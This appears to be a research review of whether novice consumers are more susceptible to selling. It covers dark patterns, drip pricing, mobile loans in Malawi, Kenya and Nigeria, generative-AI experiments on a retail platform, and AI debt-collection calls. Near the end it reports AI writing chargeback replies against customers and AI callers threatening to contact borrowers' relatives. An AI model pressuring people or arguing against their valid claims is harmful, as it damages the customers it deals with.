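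Everyone who received the letters had borrowed from this lender before. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, stresses in its summary that subtle psychological features influenced even experienced customers in a competitive market. Experience of borrowing therefore does not make people immune to advertising. It may still make them less susceptible, but the trial could not test this because the lender wrote to no first-time borrowers for comparison.

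Exposure also depends on whom a lender writes to, since one that writes only to former clients reaches people like Joseph but not people like Amina. The experiment also does not show whether the people who responded were better or worse off for borrowing.

J-PAL reports little evidence that shorter deadlines encouraged people to borrow, and demand rose sharply as the deadline moved from two weeks to six. This doesn't settle whether "available only until tonight" would hurry Amina into a loan, because even a two-week deadline leaves plenty of time to think. But it suggests that familiar sales tactics don't always work. Bertrand and colleagues found it hard to predict which features would matter, so a seller would have to find out by testing.

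### Websites that show everyone the same page

An ordinary web page can profit from a visitor's inexperience without knowing anything about her. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such pages by offering Americans a data-protection plan of doubtful value. Some participants could simply accept or decline. Others saw a mild dark pattern, such as a prominent "accept" button and a less obvious way to refuse, or an aggressive one that made them click through several screens before they could decline.

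People who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to sign up as people given a simple choice, and those who saw the aggressive version were almost four times as likely. Raising the price of the plan made little difference to how many people signed up. A website could therefore take more money from each person it persuaded without persuading many fewer people, at least within the range of prices tested.

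The aggressive dark patterns annoyed people, but the mild ones provoked no such backlash. A company can therefore use mild designs for years without driving customers away, which makes it more worrying that less educated people were more susceptible to them. But the experiment was not designed to compare novices with experienced online shoppers.

A second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse were especially effective, but telling people they must act now did not make them more likely to buy. Joseph's distrust of deadlines would have helped little against the tactics that worked best.

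Zac and colleagues, by contrast, found in an experiment that dark patterns worked on people from every group. They found only weak evidence that common markers of vulnerability, such as age, income and education, made much difference. If that is right, protecting only the people regulators regard as vulnerable would leave out most of those affected.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a difference between groups is much harder to detect than an effect on everyone. Suppose an experiment has just enough participants to detect that a design raises sign-ups by 10 percentage points. If half of them are novices, each group's effect is estimated from half the data, and the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is twice as large as for the overall effect. The experiment could reliably detect a gap between novices and experienced users only if it were at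 least about 20 points, and it would need four times as many participants to detect a gap of 10 points. Weak evidence for a gap therefore does not rule out a moderate one, and the same caution applies to the 217 insurance visits.

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed an experiment with a far larger sample on StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. Some visitors saw the full price from the start, while others saw the fees only at checkout. Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase.

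Part of the extra spending bought better seats, so buyers did not lose all of it. Someone who pays $40 more to sit much closer to the stage gets something in return, even if she would have chosen the cheaper seat had she seen the full price first. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how susceptible buyers are, but weaker evidence of how much they lose each time their choice is changed.

Practice should make the hidden ticket fee easier to handle than a late-payment penalty, because the fee appears before the buyer pays, and it appears every time. After one or two purchases, a buyer knows to expect it. But she still has to add it to each price as she compares seats, because the website shows the total only after she has picked one. Experience with the website may therefore protect regular buyers only partly.

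## What happens to first-time borrowers in mobile credit?

Economists use the term "digital credit" for small, short-term loans that people apply for, receive and repay by mobile phone. Borrowers usually deal with a short menu on a screen. If the menu leaves out a fee, such as one for late payment, they may have nobody to ask, whereas a customer in a bank branch can ask the loan officer.

Many mobile credit customers have never had a formal loan before. In studies, borrowers often misunderstand the terms and pay heavy fees, yet people who can get these loans are on average no worse off than people who can't, and some say they feel better.

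### How a phone loan works

M-Shwari, which a Kenyan bank launched with the phone company Safaricom in 2012, is a typical example of mobile credit. According to Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri's *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2019), a customer needs no credit history but must have used Safaricom's mobile-money service for at least six months. When she opens an account, a program scores her from her phone records, including how much money she receives and how often she runs out of airtime. She never sees the score, only the amount she may borrow, which can be as little as a dollar.

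If she accepts, the money goes straight to her phone. She owes a 7.5% fee and has 30 days to repay. If she is late, the lender extends the loan by another 30 days and charges 7.5% again on what she still owes. After 120 days it reports her to a credit bureau.

Customers who repay on time can borrow more on their next loan. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018) explains that lenders do this because small early loans are a cheap way to test whether new borrowers will repay, and the prospect of a larger loan gives people a reason to do so. But some borrowers may repay several small loans to qualify for a large one and then keep the money, so a default is not always a novice's mistake.

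These rules limit how much newcomers can lose on a first loan of a dollar or two, while a customer with a long record may owe hundreds. Scoring also keeps out many people who are new to digital money. In Malawi, only about 2% of mobile-money users qualified for the loan described next. Those who qualified had made about 18 transactions in three months, compared with about four for the average user.

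### What borrowers in Malawi knew and paid

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a loan that the phone company Airtel relaunched in Malawi in July 2019. Most newly eligible customers could borrow 1,000 kwacha (about $1.40), enough to buy a kilogram of rice. They owed a 10% fee after 15 days, equivalent to more than 240% a year.

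Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days. In practice, borrowers paid 12.5% as soon as they were late, and another 10% after 15 more days.

| When the borrower repays 1,000 kwacha | Owed under the published terms | Owed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Up to 15 days late | 1,125 | 1,225 |
| More than 15 days late | 1,150 | 1,325 |

Even the researchers discovered the real fee only when they analysed the loan records. Borrowers got a text message about it the day before their loan was due. Someone who had received that message on an earlier loan knew about the fee, but a first-time borrower could not have known about it before borrowing, however carefully she read the terms.

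Most borrowers didn't know the basic terms either. In a survey, 29% knew the initial fee, 47% knew when the loan was due and 46% knew that there was a late fee. Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. They repaid 47% in full but late and 4% in part, and repaid nothing on the other 11%.

Some of this lateness was clearly a mistake. Airtel recovered about a fifth of late loans within a day of the deadline by taking the money from the borrower's own account. These borrowers had the money and paid 12.5% for not sending it themselves. Only about 21% of people with at least two loans made this mistake more than once.

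But more than half of the late loans belonged to people who had too little in their accounts on the due date and later repaid in full. Knowing about the fee would not have given them the money to pay on time. Hu, Song and Yu's *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay?* presents experimental evidence that timing matters. A lender in Indonesia gave randomly chosen borrowers one or two extra days to repay, and those whose due date moved past payday as a result became 27% more likely to repay.

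Kutchova depended on late fees to be profitable. In an earlier version of the Malawi paper, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021) calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged only the published 2.5%. The lender therefore profits most from customers who have enough money to repay but forget the deadline. This resembles Gabaix and Laibson's market with hidden add-ons, except that even customers who looked up the price would have found the wrong one.

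Younger and more educated customers paid more in late fees, partly because they borrowed more. The poorest customers did not pay the most. Everyone in that comparison was new to Kutchova, so it doesn't show whether newcomers paid more than returning customers.

### Comparing people on either side of a credit score

People who borrow differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would not show what the loans did. Airtel's credit scores allowed a better comparison. A scoring firm rated about 590,000 customers, and only those with 834 points or more could borrow. Customers with 833 points are almost identical to those with 834, except that they can't get a loan. If nothing else changes abruptly at that score, any sudden difference in people's finances there must come from access to credit. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

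Brailovskaya and colleagues surveyed 3,996 people with scores close to the cutoff. Access to the loan raised the share who were satisfied with their financial well-being by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 20), from 55%. A broader index, covering things like paying bills and having enough food, did not change.

The rise in satisfaction is surprisingly large for such small loans. Only about a third of customers just above the cutoff borrowed, and they borrowed a total of less than $6 each over nine months. If the loans helped only the people who took them, satisfaction among borrowers would have had to rise by about 35 points. Perhaps knowing they could borrow reassured people who never did, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The safer conclusion is that the loans did the average customer no detectable harm.

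The comparison left out people who had used Kutchova before the relaunch, so these customers were new to it, but not all of them were new to borrowing by phone. In the previous three months, 57% had taken airtime on credit, typically paying about 11% for a week or two, and these borrowers averaged more than six such loans. The study is therefore better evidence of how people fare with an unfamiliar loan than of how they fare when they have never borrowed by phone.

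### A lesson that increased borrowing

Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether telling borrowers the loan terms would help them by randomly dividing 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups. One group received an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes, plus text messages with the terms. The lesson described a shopkeeper choosing between a loan and other sources of money, and covered the 10% fee, the due date, late fees and the risk of a bad credit record. A second group received only the text messages. A third received a three-minute call that mentioned Kutchova without explaining its terms, and the fourth received nothing.

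Only about half of the people offered the lesson took it, but knowledge improved in the group as a whole. The share who knew the 10% fee rose by 18 percentage points, from 30%, and the share who knew about late fees rose by 15 points, from 28%.

They also borrowed more over the next nine months. The share who took a loan rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 40.6%, and the average amount borrowed rose by 9%. The lesson made no clear difference to whether people repaid a given loan on time. But because they took more loans, they had more chances to default, and the share in default rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%.

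The most likely explanation is that some people hadn't borrowed because they expected the loan to cost more than it did. About 65% of those who completed the lesson said it made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought, and only 10% said it made the loan seem more expensive. The increase didn't occur after the shorter call, so a reminder that the loan existed doesn't explain it.

However, the lesson had a serious flaw, because it quoted the published late fee of 2.5%, which was one-fifth of the true fee. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that this drove the result, since most people hadn't known there was a late fee. But the true figure might have put off people who first heard of the fee in the lesson.

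The increases are also small and somewhat uncertain. Before the lesson, the group assigned to it was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have borrowed, and the researchers adjusted for this difference when they estimated the lesson's effect on borrowing. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence for more borrowing and more default fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

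When asked about the lesson, people who had already taken a Kutchova loan were about as likely as the others to say that the loan now seemed cheaper. J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, a summary of the experiment, likewise reports no significant difference in knowledge between new and returning borrowers. But the returning borrowers had first gained access only weeks before, so this compares people with no experience of the product to people with very little.

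### Nigeria and Kenya

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with a Nigerian lender whose customers apply through a smartphone app. The lender charged 15% to 22% a month, with no late fee, and refused further loans to anyone who defaulted. For the trial, it approved a random half of new applicants regardless of their credit scores and screened the others as usual.

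The researchers interviewed 1,618 people after about three months. Among applicants whose credit scores would normally have ruled them out, automatic approval increased borrowing by about $30 and raised an index of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, that would move an average person above about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. Income and spending did not change measurably, and offering people larger loans made no clear difference.

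This is the strongest evidence that phone loans can help newcomers, but the interviews came early, when applicants had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received. Many had therefore benefited from a loan without yet bearing its full cost. The lender invited all 46,937 people in the trial to take the survey, but only about 3% ended up in the analysis. Borrowers in trouble may have been especially reluctant to answer. The researchers adjusted for differences in response between the two groups, but they could not observe everything that made people reply.

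The Nigerian study also shows that borrowers got better at predicting whether they would borrow again as they took more loans. New applicants thought they had a 62% chance of borrowing again within 30 days, but only 42% did. In the United States, inexperienced payday borrowers have instead tended to underestimate how much they will borrow, a mistake more likely to lead to unplanned debt.

The Kenyan study of M-Shwari followed people for longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a credit-score cutoff, as in Malawi, and surveyed 4,136 customers at least 18 months after they had opened their accounts. About 68% of households just below the cutoff had cut some spending after a misfortune such as illness or a lost job, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those just above it. They found no effect on savings or assets. Some people below the cutoff became eligible later, so the study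 compares earlier and later access to credit rather than loans and no loans.

The Kenyan borrowers started as newcomers, but many had taken several loans by the time of the survey. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the first loan from the effects of later ones.

Another Kenyan lender randomly approved some applicants it would otherwise have rejected. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, found that these borrowers' monthly incomes rose by 21% relative to those of similar applicants who got no loan. They also found some evidence of larger gains among people without a credit-bureau score, who are probably newer to formal borrowing. However, the main results include only people who applied to the lender again, so they leave out anyone who was ruined by the first loan and never came back. A further analysis used phone data from people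 who kept the app, but a ruined borrower may well have deleted it.

Even-Tov warned in Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans financial health despite shortfalls* that the findings come from one lender and may not apply to others, some of which are predatory. In *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?*, Kirui, Vyas and colleagues (2026) looked across the Kenyan market, using national surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024. They found that people who used app-based loans had weaker emergency savings than similar people who didn't. The loans may have drained their savings, or people without savings may have had more need to borrow.

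### Making borrowers wait

Phone lenders advertise their speed, which could be a problem if people borrow in haste. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied a Mexican lender that took applications all day but sent the money in batches, two to four times a day. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, and those who just missed one waited about ten hours longer than those who just made it. The extra wait reduced the default rate by 5.6 percentage points, or 21%.

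Hardly anyone cancelled a loan during the wait, so the wait must have changed what borrowers did rather than who borrowed. The improvement came mainly from married people whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day. Burlando and colleagues suggest that the overnight delay gave these borrowers time to reconsider how to spend the money or discuss it with their partners. The researchers can't say whether the wait made borrowers better off, since some may have needed the money at once.

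Unusually, this study reports separate results for first-time and repeat loans. Borrowers defaulted on 32% of first loans and 22% of later ones. The lender refused further loans to people who had failed to repay, so repeat borrowers would default less even if nobody had learned from experience.

The delay raised repayment by 5.4 points on first loans and 7.4 points on repeat loans. Only the second result is statistically significant, but the difference between them is too uncertain to show that repeat borrowers benefited more. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of first-time borrowers to 11 points in favour of repeat borrowers. First-time borrowers also normally waited longer, 24 hours on average compared with nine, partly because the lender phoned them to check their identity. The study found no sign that haste harms first-time borrowers more, though it could easily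 have missed a moderate difference.

The delay came after people had applied, so the result is evidence about hasty spending and only indirectly about a deadline like the one in Amina's offer, which would hurry her into accepting a loan.

### After default

Most of these studies reveal little about what happens to people who stop paying. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, reports an experiment with borrowers whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. Burlando (2024) registered the experiment for Zambia in *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion*. All four groups received text reminders. Offering a plan of four weekly payments raised the share of borrowers who paid anything from 16% to 25%.

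Other borrowers received a message saying that they could borrow again once they repaid. The message did not improve repayment on average, and it may have worsened their stress and financial security, perhaps by reminding them that they had no access to credit.

At the start of the experiment, 59% of respondents believed that repaying late would permanently bar them from borrowing. The lender had just dropped that rule for people who repaid, without announcing the change. So experienced borrowers can be misinformed because they correctly remember the old terms. The summary of the experiment doesn't separate the results for first-time and repeat borrowers.

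### How people can pay heavy fees and be no worse off

The small size of the loans explains much of the apparent conflict in Malawi. The average Kutchova borrower took out about $18 in loans over ten months and paid $1.73 in late fees. That is a high price for so little credit, but a survey of general financial well-being would be unlikely to detect a $1.73 loss. Fees at the same percentage would matter much more on larger loans, and the Nigerian lender offered up to $528 to customers who had worked their way up to larger loans.

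Many borrowers also had few good alternatives. Of the 71 people who described what they did after Kutchova's system turned down their request, about half had reduced the expense or given it up. Moneylenders charged about 36% over two months. A borrower could misunderstand the late fee, pay it, and still be better off than without the loan.

This affects whether we should say that the lender exploited her. The average customer in Malawi was no worse off than she would have been without a loan, but anyone who repaid a few days late paid 10% of the amount borrowed on top of what she would have owed under Airtel's published terms. The studies only compare having the loan with having no loan. They suggest that banning the loans could hurt people, but they give no reason to think that hiding the fee helps borrowers.

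Short follow-up is a better explanation for the Nigerian results than for the Kenyan ones, because households in Kenya still seemed to benefit after 18 months. But the consequences of default can change. In Malawi, the lender threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau but, as far as the researchers could tell, had not yet done so. If it started reporting them, defaulting on the same loan could harm borrowers far more.

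Loans may also hurt some borrowers even when the average effect is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people take a new loan, and eight gain $3 each while two lose $10 each. The average gain is $0.40. If both losers are among the four who had never borrowed from anyone before, those four lose an average of $3.50, while the other six gain $3 each. A study that reported only the overall average would show a small benefit.

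None of the studies rules this out. The trial in Nigeria and the comparison in Malawi show that people new to a particular lender do not lose on average, which is evidence against the idea that such loans harm most newcomers. But no study compares how the loans affect the well-being of first-time and experienced borrowers. The closest evidence is from Kenya, where people without credit-bureau scores, the less experienced group, seemed to gain more.

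### Loans that people took after an advertisement

On 23 July 2019, Airtel told eligible customers that Kutchova was available again. They took out more than 2,000 loans that day, compared with about 1,000 in a normal week. Brailovskaya and colleagues found that borrowers repaid these loans less often than other loans. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimated that the lender lost an average of 10% on these loans.

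Customers aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those aged 25 to 59 to borrow during the two days of the surge, and people over 60 were less likely. Education made no clear difference. The comparison included only new customers, so it doesn't show that inexperience with the loan made people more responsive. Airtel also didn't choose at random who would hear about the loan, so something else about the people who borrowed first may explain why they repaid less.

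Still, the surge is the closest these studies come to measuring persuasion. Their main results measure the effect of being able to borrow, and in Nigeria everyone had already applied for a loan. An effective salesperson also brings in people who would not otherwise have borrowed, and for them the loss per changed choice could be much higher. Loans sold by persuasion could therefore do harm on average even if the average loan helps its borrower.

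The lenders studied here used automation to score customers, set limits and send standard messages. None used a chatbot that could answer a customer's doubts or adapt its pitch to her, as some lenders' AI callers now can. The studies therefore provide much evidence about what a loan costs a newcomer but little about how easily a conversation could persuade her to take one. If a chatbot persuaded Amina to take a loan she hadn't been looking for, the people who borrowed in the July surge would probably be a better guide to her prospects than the average customer.

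## Do novice online shoppers respond more to AI selling, and does it harm them?

Unlike the phone lenders' systems, generative AI can answer customers' questions. One of the world's largest online retail platforms has tested it on millions of its shoppers, and Fang and colleagues analysed seven of these experiments. Four of the experiments allowed them to compare shoppers by experience. In those four, AI raised spending by a larger percentage among people who had bought little on the platform recently than among regular buyers. But nobody measured what the extra purchases were worth to the people who made them.

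### Seven experiments on one platform

The platform sells goods across borders to shoppers in more than 100 countries and regions. Between September 2023 and June 2024, it added generative AI to seven parts of its business and tested each addition in a randomized experiment. Six experiments randomly assigned customers to groups, and the one on Google advertisements randomly assigned products. Prices were the same in both groups.

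| Experiment | Control group received | AI group received | Size | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | An automatic notice that no service was available | A chatbot that answered questions | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Search refinement | Basic translation of their search | Translation based on what they seemed to mean | 1.8 million shoppers | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, if there was any | An AI-written description above it | 4.8 million shoppers | +2.1% |
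| Push messages | Human-written phone notifications | Some AI-written notifications | 13.7 million shoppers | +1.6%, not significant |
| Google ad titles | The sellers' own titles | Titles rewritten by AI | 1.2 million products | −4.6%, not significant |
| Chargeback defence | Replies by sellers and human agents | Replies by sellers and AI | About 30,000 shoppers | No sales data |
| Live chat translation | Agents writing in English | The same agents with AI translation | About 200,000 shoppers | No sales data |

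The chatbot raised sales the most, but everyone in that experiment had asked a question about a product, and the control group got no answer. When the platform compared the chatbot with human staff, sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance, and about the same share of people bought something. Most of the 16.3% increase therefore seems to come from answering customers at all, and human staff would probably have sold about as much.

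The push-message test was different because both groups received advertising. There were about 2,000 versions of the human-written notifications and nearly 2.7 million of the AI-written ones, so the AI could vary its pitch far more from person to person. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI-written messages, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the true effect of those messages.

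For the last two experiments in the table, the platform supplied only its own analysts' estimates. In the first, customer satisfaction with live chat rose by 5.2%. The second, on chargeback defence, is the only case in which the AI argued against customers. A chargeback happens when a customer asks the bank to reverse a card payment, for example because the goods never arrived. AI helped sellers write their replies, and their success rate rose by 15%. The estimate does not separate unfounded claims, where a seller's win was the fairer outcome, from sound ones, where customers lost money they should have got back.

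### New customers or infrequent buyers?

Fang and colleagues split the shoppers in the first four experiments at the median in three ways: by spending over the previous 30 days, by logins over the same period, and by years registered.

In 11 of these 12 sales comparisons, the less experienced group had the larger percentage increase, and in five the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level. All five measured experience by recent spending or recent logins. When experience was measured by years registered, which is closest to what most people mean by a newcomer, the newer customers had the larger percentage increase in every experiment, but the gap was never statistically significant.

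If experience is measured by recent spending, a person who joined ten years ago but bought nothing last month counts as inexperienced. Such cases may be common, since 68% of shoppers in the search experiment fell into the low-spending "half", presumably because so many had spent nothing that month. Some low spenders may respond more because they still need things that regular buyers have just bought. They may also be poorer, and the experiments can't separate inexperience from other things that keep people from buying.

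### Percentages and dollars

The differences are largest when shoppers are split by recent spending. In the table below, the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI had the same percentage effect on both groups.

| Experiment | Low spenders | High spenders | p-value | Extra sales per 1,000 low spenders | Extra sales per 1,000 high spenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
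| Pre-sale chatbot | +27.8% | +6.8% | 0.06 | $343 | $159 |
| Search refinement | +7.5% | −0.6% | 0.005 | $106 | −$22 |
| Product descriptions | +5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0005 | $20.60 | $0.22 |
| Push messages | +20.6% | −5.9% | 0.0003 | $2.38 | −$2.50 |

The dollar figures cover different periods, from one day for the push messages to two months for the chatbot, so they can be compared only within a row. None of the decreases among high spenders is statistically significant.

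Among 1,000 low spenders who asked a question and got no answer, about 48 bought something. With the chatbot, about 61 did. Among 1,000 high spenders, the number rose from about 78 to about 91. The chatbot therefore added 13 buyers per 1,000 in both groups, or 1.3 percentage points. That is a 27% increase for low spenders and a 16% increase for high spenders, because fewer low spenders would have bought without the chatbot.

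In the other three experiments, low spenders also increased their spending by more in dollars, while high spenders spent about the same as before or slightly less, so different starting levels don't fully explain the gaps in sales. But Fang and colleagues tested only the gaps in percentages, and the gaps in dollars are less certain. Based on the standard errors they report, the gap per 1,000 shoppers is about $20 for product descriptions (95% confidence interval about $4 to $37) and about $5 for push messages ($1 to $8). The gap for search is larger, about $128, but could be due to chance (−$31 to $287). The chatbot's gap of $184 is even less certain.

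The number of extra buyers is a closer measure of susceptibility than the extra dollars. When shoppers are split by recent spending, only push messages show a clear difference on that measure, adding about 11 buyers per 100,000 low spenders and none among high spenders. AI-written product descriptions added between five and six buyers per 10,000 in both groups. When Fang and colleagues split shoppers by years registered instead, the clear difference was in search, which added about 19 buyers per 10,000 newer customers and none among those registered longer.

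Product descriptions gained about as many buyers in both groups, but they raised sales only among low spenders because those shoppers placed larger orders. Low spenders' average order rose by $0.45, or 4.1%, in the product description experiment and by $1.22, or 5.1%, in the search experiment. High spenders' average order did not change significantly in either experiment.

Low spenders placed larger orders with AI. They are an exception to one of the study's main conclusions, that AI brought in more buyers without making each buyer spend more on average. The extra buyers are unlikely to explain the larger orders by themselves. In the search experiment there were so few of them that each would have had to spend almost $90 to account for the increase, when a typical low spender's order was about $24. Some low spenders who would have bought something anyway probably chose more expensive items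 or more items. They may have found products that suited them better, or spent more than they needed to.

### Better search and better advertising

Search refinement mostly helps shoppers find what they want. If a Polish shopper types a colloquial name for a pram cover, a word-for-word translation into English may bring up car parts, while a system that interprets the phrase correctly will find pram covers. She reads nothing written by the AI, and the product pages stay the same. The experiment covered only searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the platform's ordinary translation had handled badly.

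Shoppers in the AI group clicked on a larger share of the products they saw. Those who ordered also appear to have looked at slightly fewer products before buying, though the evidence for this is weaker. Both results suggest that shoppers found what they wanted more easily. Regular buyers may have already learned which search words work on the site, which would explain why newer customers gained more from a system that understood everyday words.

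Push messages are closer to persuasion because the platform sends them to people who haven't asked for anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that the AI-written ones worked on infrequent buyers by making promotions "more relevant or salient". A salient message can get a shopper's attention without telling her about a product she has a use for. The experiment measured clicks and purchases, which would rise whether the messages were relevant or only salient.

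High spenders may have learned to ignore such notifications whoever writes them, as Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge would predict. But if experience with notifications were the whole explanation, people who log in often should also respond less. When Fang and colleagues split shoppers by login days, the effect of the messages on sales did not differ significantly between the groups. The messages may work best on people who seldom buy but browse often enough to know the app well.

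An AI-written description can tell shoppers what a product is made of, but it can also make the product sound better than it is. In the product-description experiment, sales among English-language shoppers rose by 6.5% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of description and did not change for products that had more. That suggests shoppers were responding to information that had been missing. However, the number of buyers rose by nearly the same amount for both kinds of product, so the difference in sales came mainly from the size of orders.

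### Did inexperienced shoppers benefit?

Fang and colleagues conclude that less experienced consumers gain the most. The Marketing Science Institute's recap, *How GenAI Generates Revenue in Online Retail*, likewise states that they "benefit the most". Columbia Business School quotes Dante Donati, a co-author of the study, as saying that AI makes shopping "clearer, simpler, and more trustworthy" for consumers. But the study compares less and more experienced consumers by the increase in sales, which a dark pattern could also produce.

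The main evidence against harm comes from returns and ratings. The share of orders returned fell by 3.9% with AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written push messages, and did not change significantly with the chatbot or search refinement. The share of four- and five-star ratings did not fall significantly in any experiment. It rose by 4.5% with the chatbot, but that increase is only weakly significant.

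The fall in returns with the new product descriptions is good evidence that AI helped some people. Only about one in 80 buyers in the AI group bought because of the new descriptions. Even if none of these buyers had returned anything, the overall return rate would have fallen by only 1.3%. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people who would have bought something anyway, but who made choices they regretted less because the descriptions were better.

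But the study reports returns and ratings only for all buyers together, not by experience. High spenders made up 71% of the buyers in the push-message experiment, so the average mostly reflects their behavior. Suppose both groups would otherwise return goods equally often, and the messages cut returns by 20% among high spenders but raised them by 10% among low spenders. The overall rate would still fall by about 11.4%, the drop the study found. Nothing in particular suggests this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

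Return rates are also a weak test of whether buyers regretted the purchases that AI caused. About 18 in every 100 buyers who had the chatbot would not have bought anything without it. If these extra buyers returned goods twice as often as the others, the overall return rate would rise by about 18%. The measured increase was 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9% decrease to a 13% increase. Regret on that scale is therefore unlikely, but if the extra buyers returned goods one and a half times as often as the others, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

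Half of the orders in the push-message experiment were worth less than $8, so many disappointed buyers may not have bothered to return them. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year, but the platform normally accepts them for a much shorter time, so a fault that appears after several months would not lead to a return. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, sellers can profit longest from products whose faults take time to appear. Ratings are voluntary, and only about 13% of buyers in the push-message experiment left one.

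The platform withheld the chatbot's conversations to protect customers' privacy and its own confidential information, so outsiders can't check what the chatbot told people. The chatbot gained more buyers for slow-selling products than for popular ones. Slow-selling products usually have fewer reviews, which makes honest answers about them especially useful but also makes it especially hard for shoppers to catch false ones.

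The possible losses from extra spending were small, however. If everything that low spenders bought because of the chatbot was worthless to them, they lost an average of 34 cents each over two months, far less than the $1.73 that a typical borrower in Malawi paid in late fees. They gained if the goods were worth more to them than they paid. People could also lose by switching to a worse product at the same price, which would not show up in sales.

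Some of the extra sales may have been purchases that shoppers would otherwise have made later, such as a lamp bought today because of a notification instead of next month. Fang and colleagues found no sign that purchases elsewhere on the platform fell during the experiments, but they had no data on later purchases. They also could not tell whether AI increased sales by informing people or by persuading them.

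The researchers became more cautious as they revised the paper. In February 2026 they wrote that the results suggested better decisions rather than "deceptive or impulsive purchases". By June they described returns and ratings as "useful but imperfect evidence" and listed persuasion, trust and novelty among the possible reasons for the higher sales. The later wording fits the data better. The case that newcomers benefited is strongest for search refinement, where the AI had little opportunity to mislead anyone, and weakest for push messages, where the difference in susceptibility between new and experienced shoppers was clearest.

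### The platform's role

The platform ran the experiments itself and chose which uses of AI to test, partly by how much it expected them to increase sales. Kaifu Zhang, one of the five authors, works for the platform, and Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan were paid or unpaid consultants to it during the project. Donati and Miklos Sarvary declare no conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason for more caution about the authors' interpretation of the results than about the sales figures. The randomisation produced well-matched groups, and the study includes a failed use of AI, in which AI-written Google titles dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival" and clicks on the advertisements fell by about 10%.

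The experiments also used AI models from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are far more capable, and by 2025 the platform used generative AI in more than 60 parts of its business. A newer chatbot might answer questions more accurately and be more persuasive, so the size of these effects and the gap between groups may both have changed.

Shoppers have also changed since August 2024, when ChatGPT began to show links to online shops. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* reports that people who follow these links have become more likely to buy, while their average order has become smaller. The likely reason is that users are getting better at using the chatbot, and for now the links mainly serve people who are already proficient. This proficiency comes from experience with AI, whereas Fang and colleagues measured experience with a shop.

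### Who meets the AI in the first place

Everyone in the chatbot experiment had already asked a question, so it measured the effect on people who seek help but not how many newcomers seek it. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, people with an established relationship with the site are the most likely to use its built-in AI assistant. If other shops are similar, newcomers are less exposed than established customers to assistants that users have to open themselves.

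Push messages raised a low spender's spending by only about a quarter of a cent in a day, but the platform can send them daily without the customer asking. Fang and colleagues estimate yearly effects by assuming that a shopper could get a notification every day and uses the chatbot once every two months. On that basis, a low spender would spend about $0.87 more a year because of the messages and $2.06 more because of the chatbot. If all the messages in the AI group had been AI-written, instead of 40%, the figure for messages would be about $2.17. Both figures for messages depend on people responding to the three-hundredth notification as they did to the first, which is doubtful.

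## Does AI sway borrowers and investors more than people do?

Bad decisions about loans and savings can cost people far more than an unneeded purchase. Lenders and banks use AI to chase late payments and recommend investments, which their staff have long done, so researchers can compare AI with people. In the most detailed studies, AI did worse than human callers at getting late borrowers to pay, but better than human advisers at steering investors towards a fund, even when it was the wrong one. None of these studies was designed to compare novices with experienced customers, but each provides some evidence about them.

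### Debt collection by phone

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that introduced AI callers in 2018. Their data cover debts that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022. The AI spoke in a voice that people could easily tell was synthetic. It stated the debt, asked the borrower to pay within two hours, sorted the answer into one of seven types and replied from a script. If borrowers had no money, it might suggest that they ask family or friends for a loan. It also warned of late fees, a damaged credit record or calls to the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues.

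The lender ran a randomized experiment on about 147,000 borrowers who were late for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan (about $42) in total. Humans called half of them throughout. AI called the other half for four days before humans took over. The table shows how much of the overdue payment each group had repaid, with later payments counted at a discount.

| Days after the due date | AI first, then humans | Humans only | Gap in percentage points |
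|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

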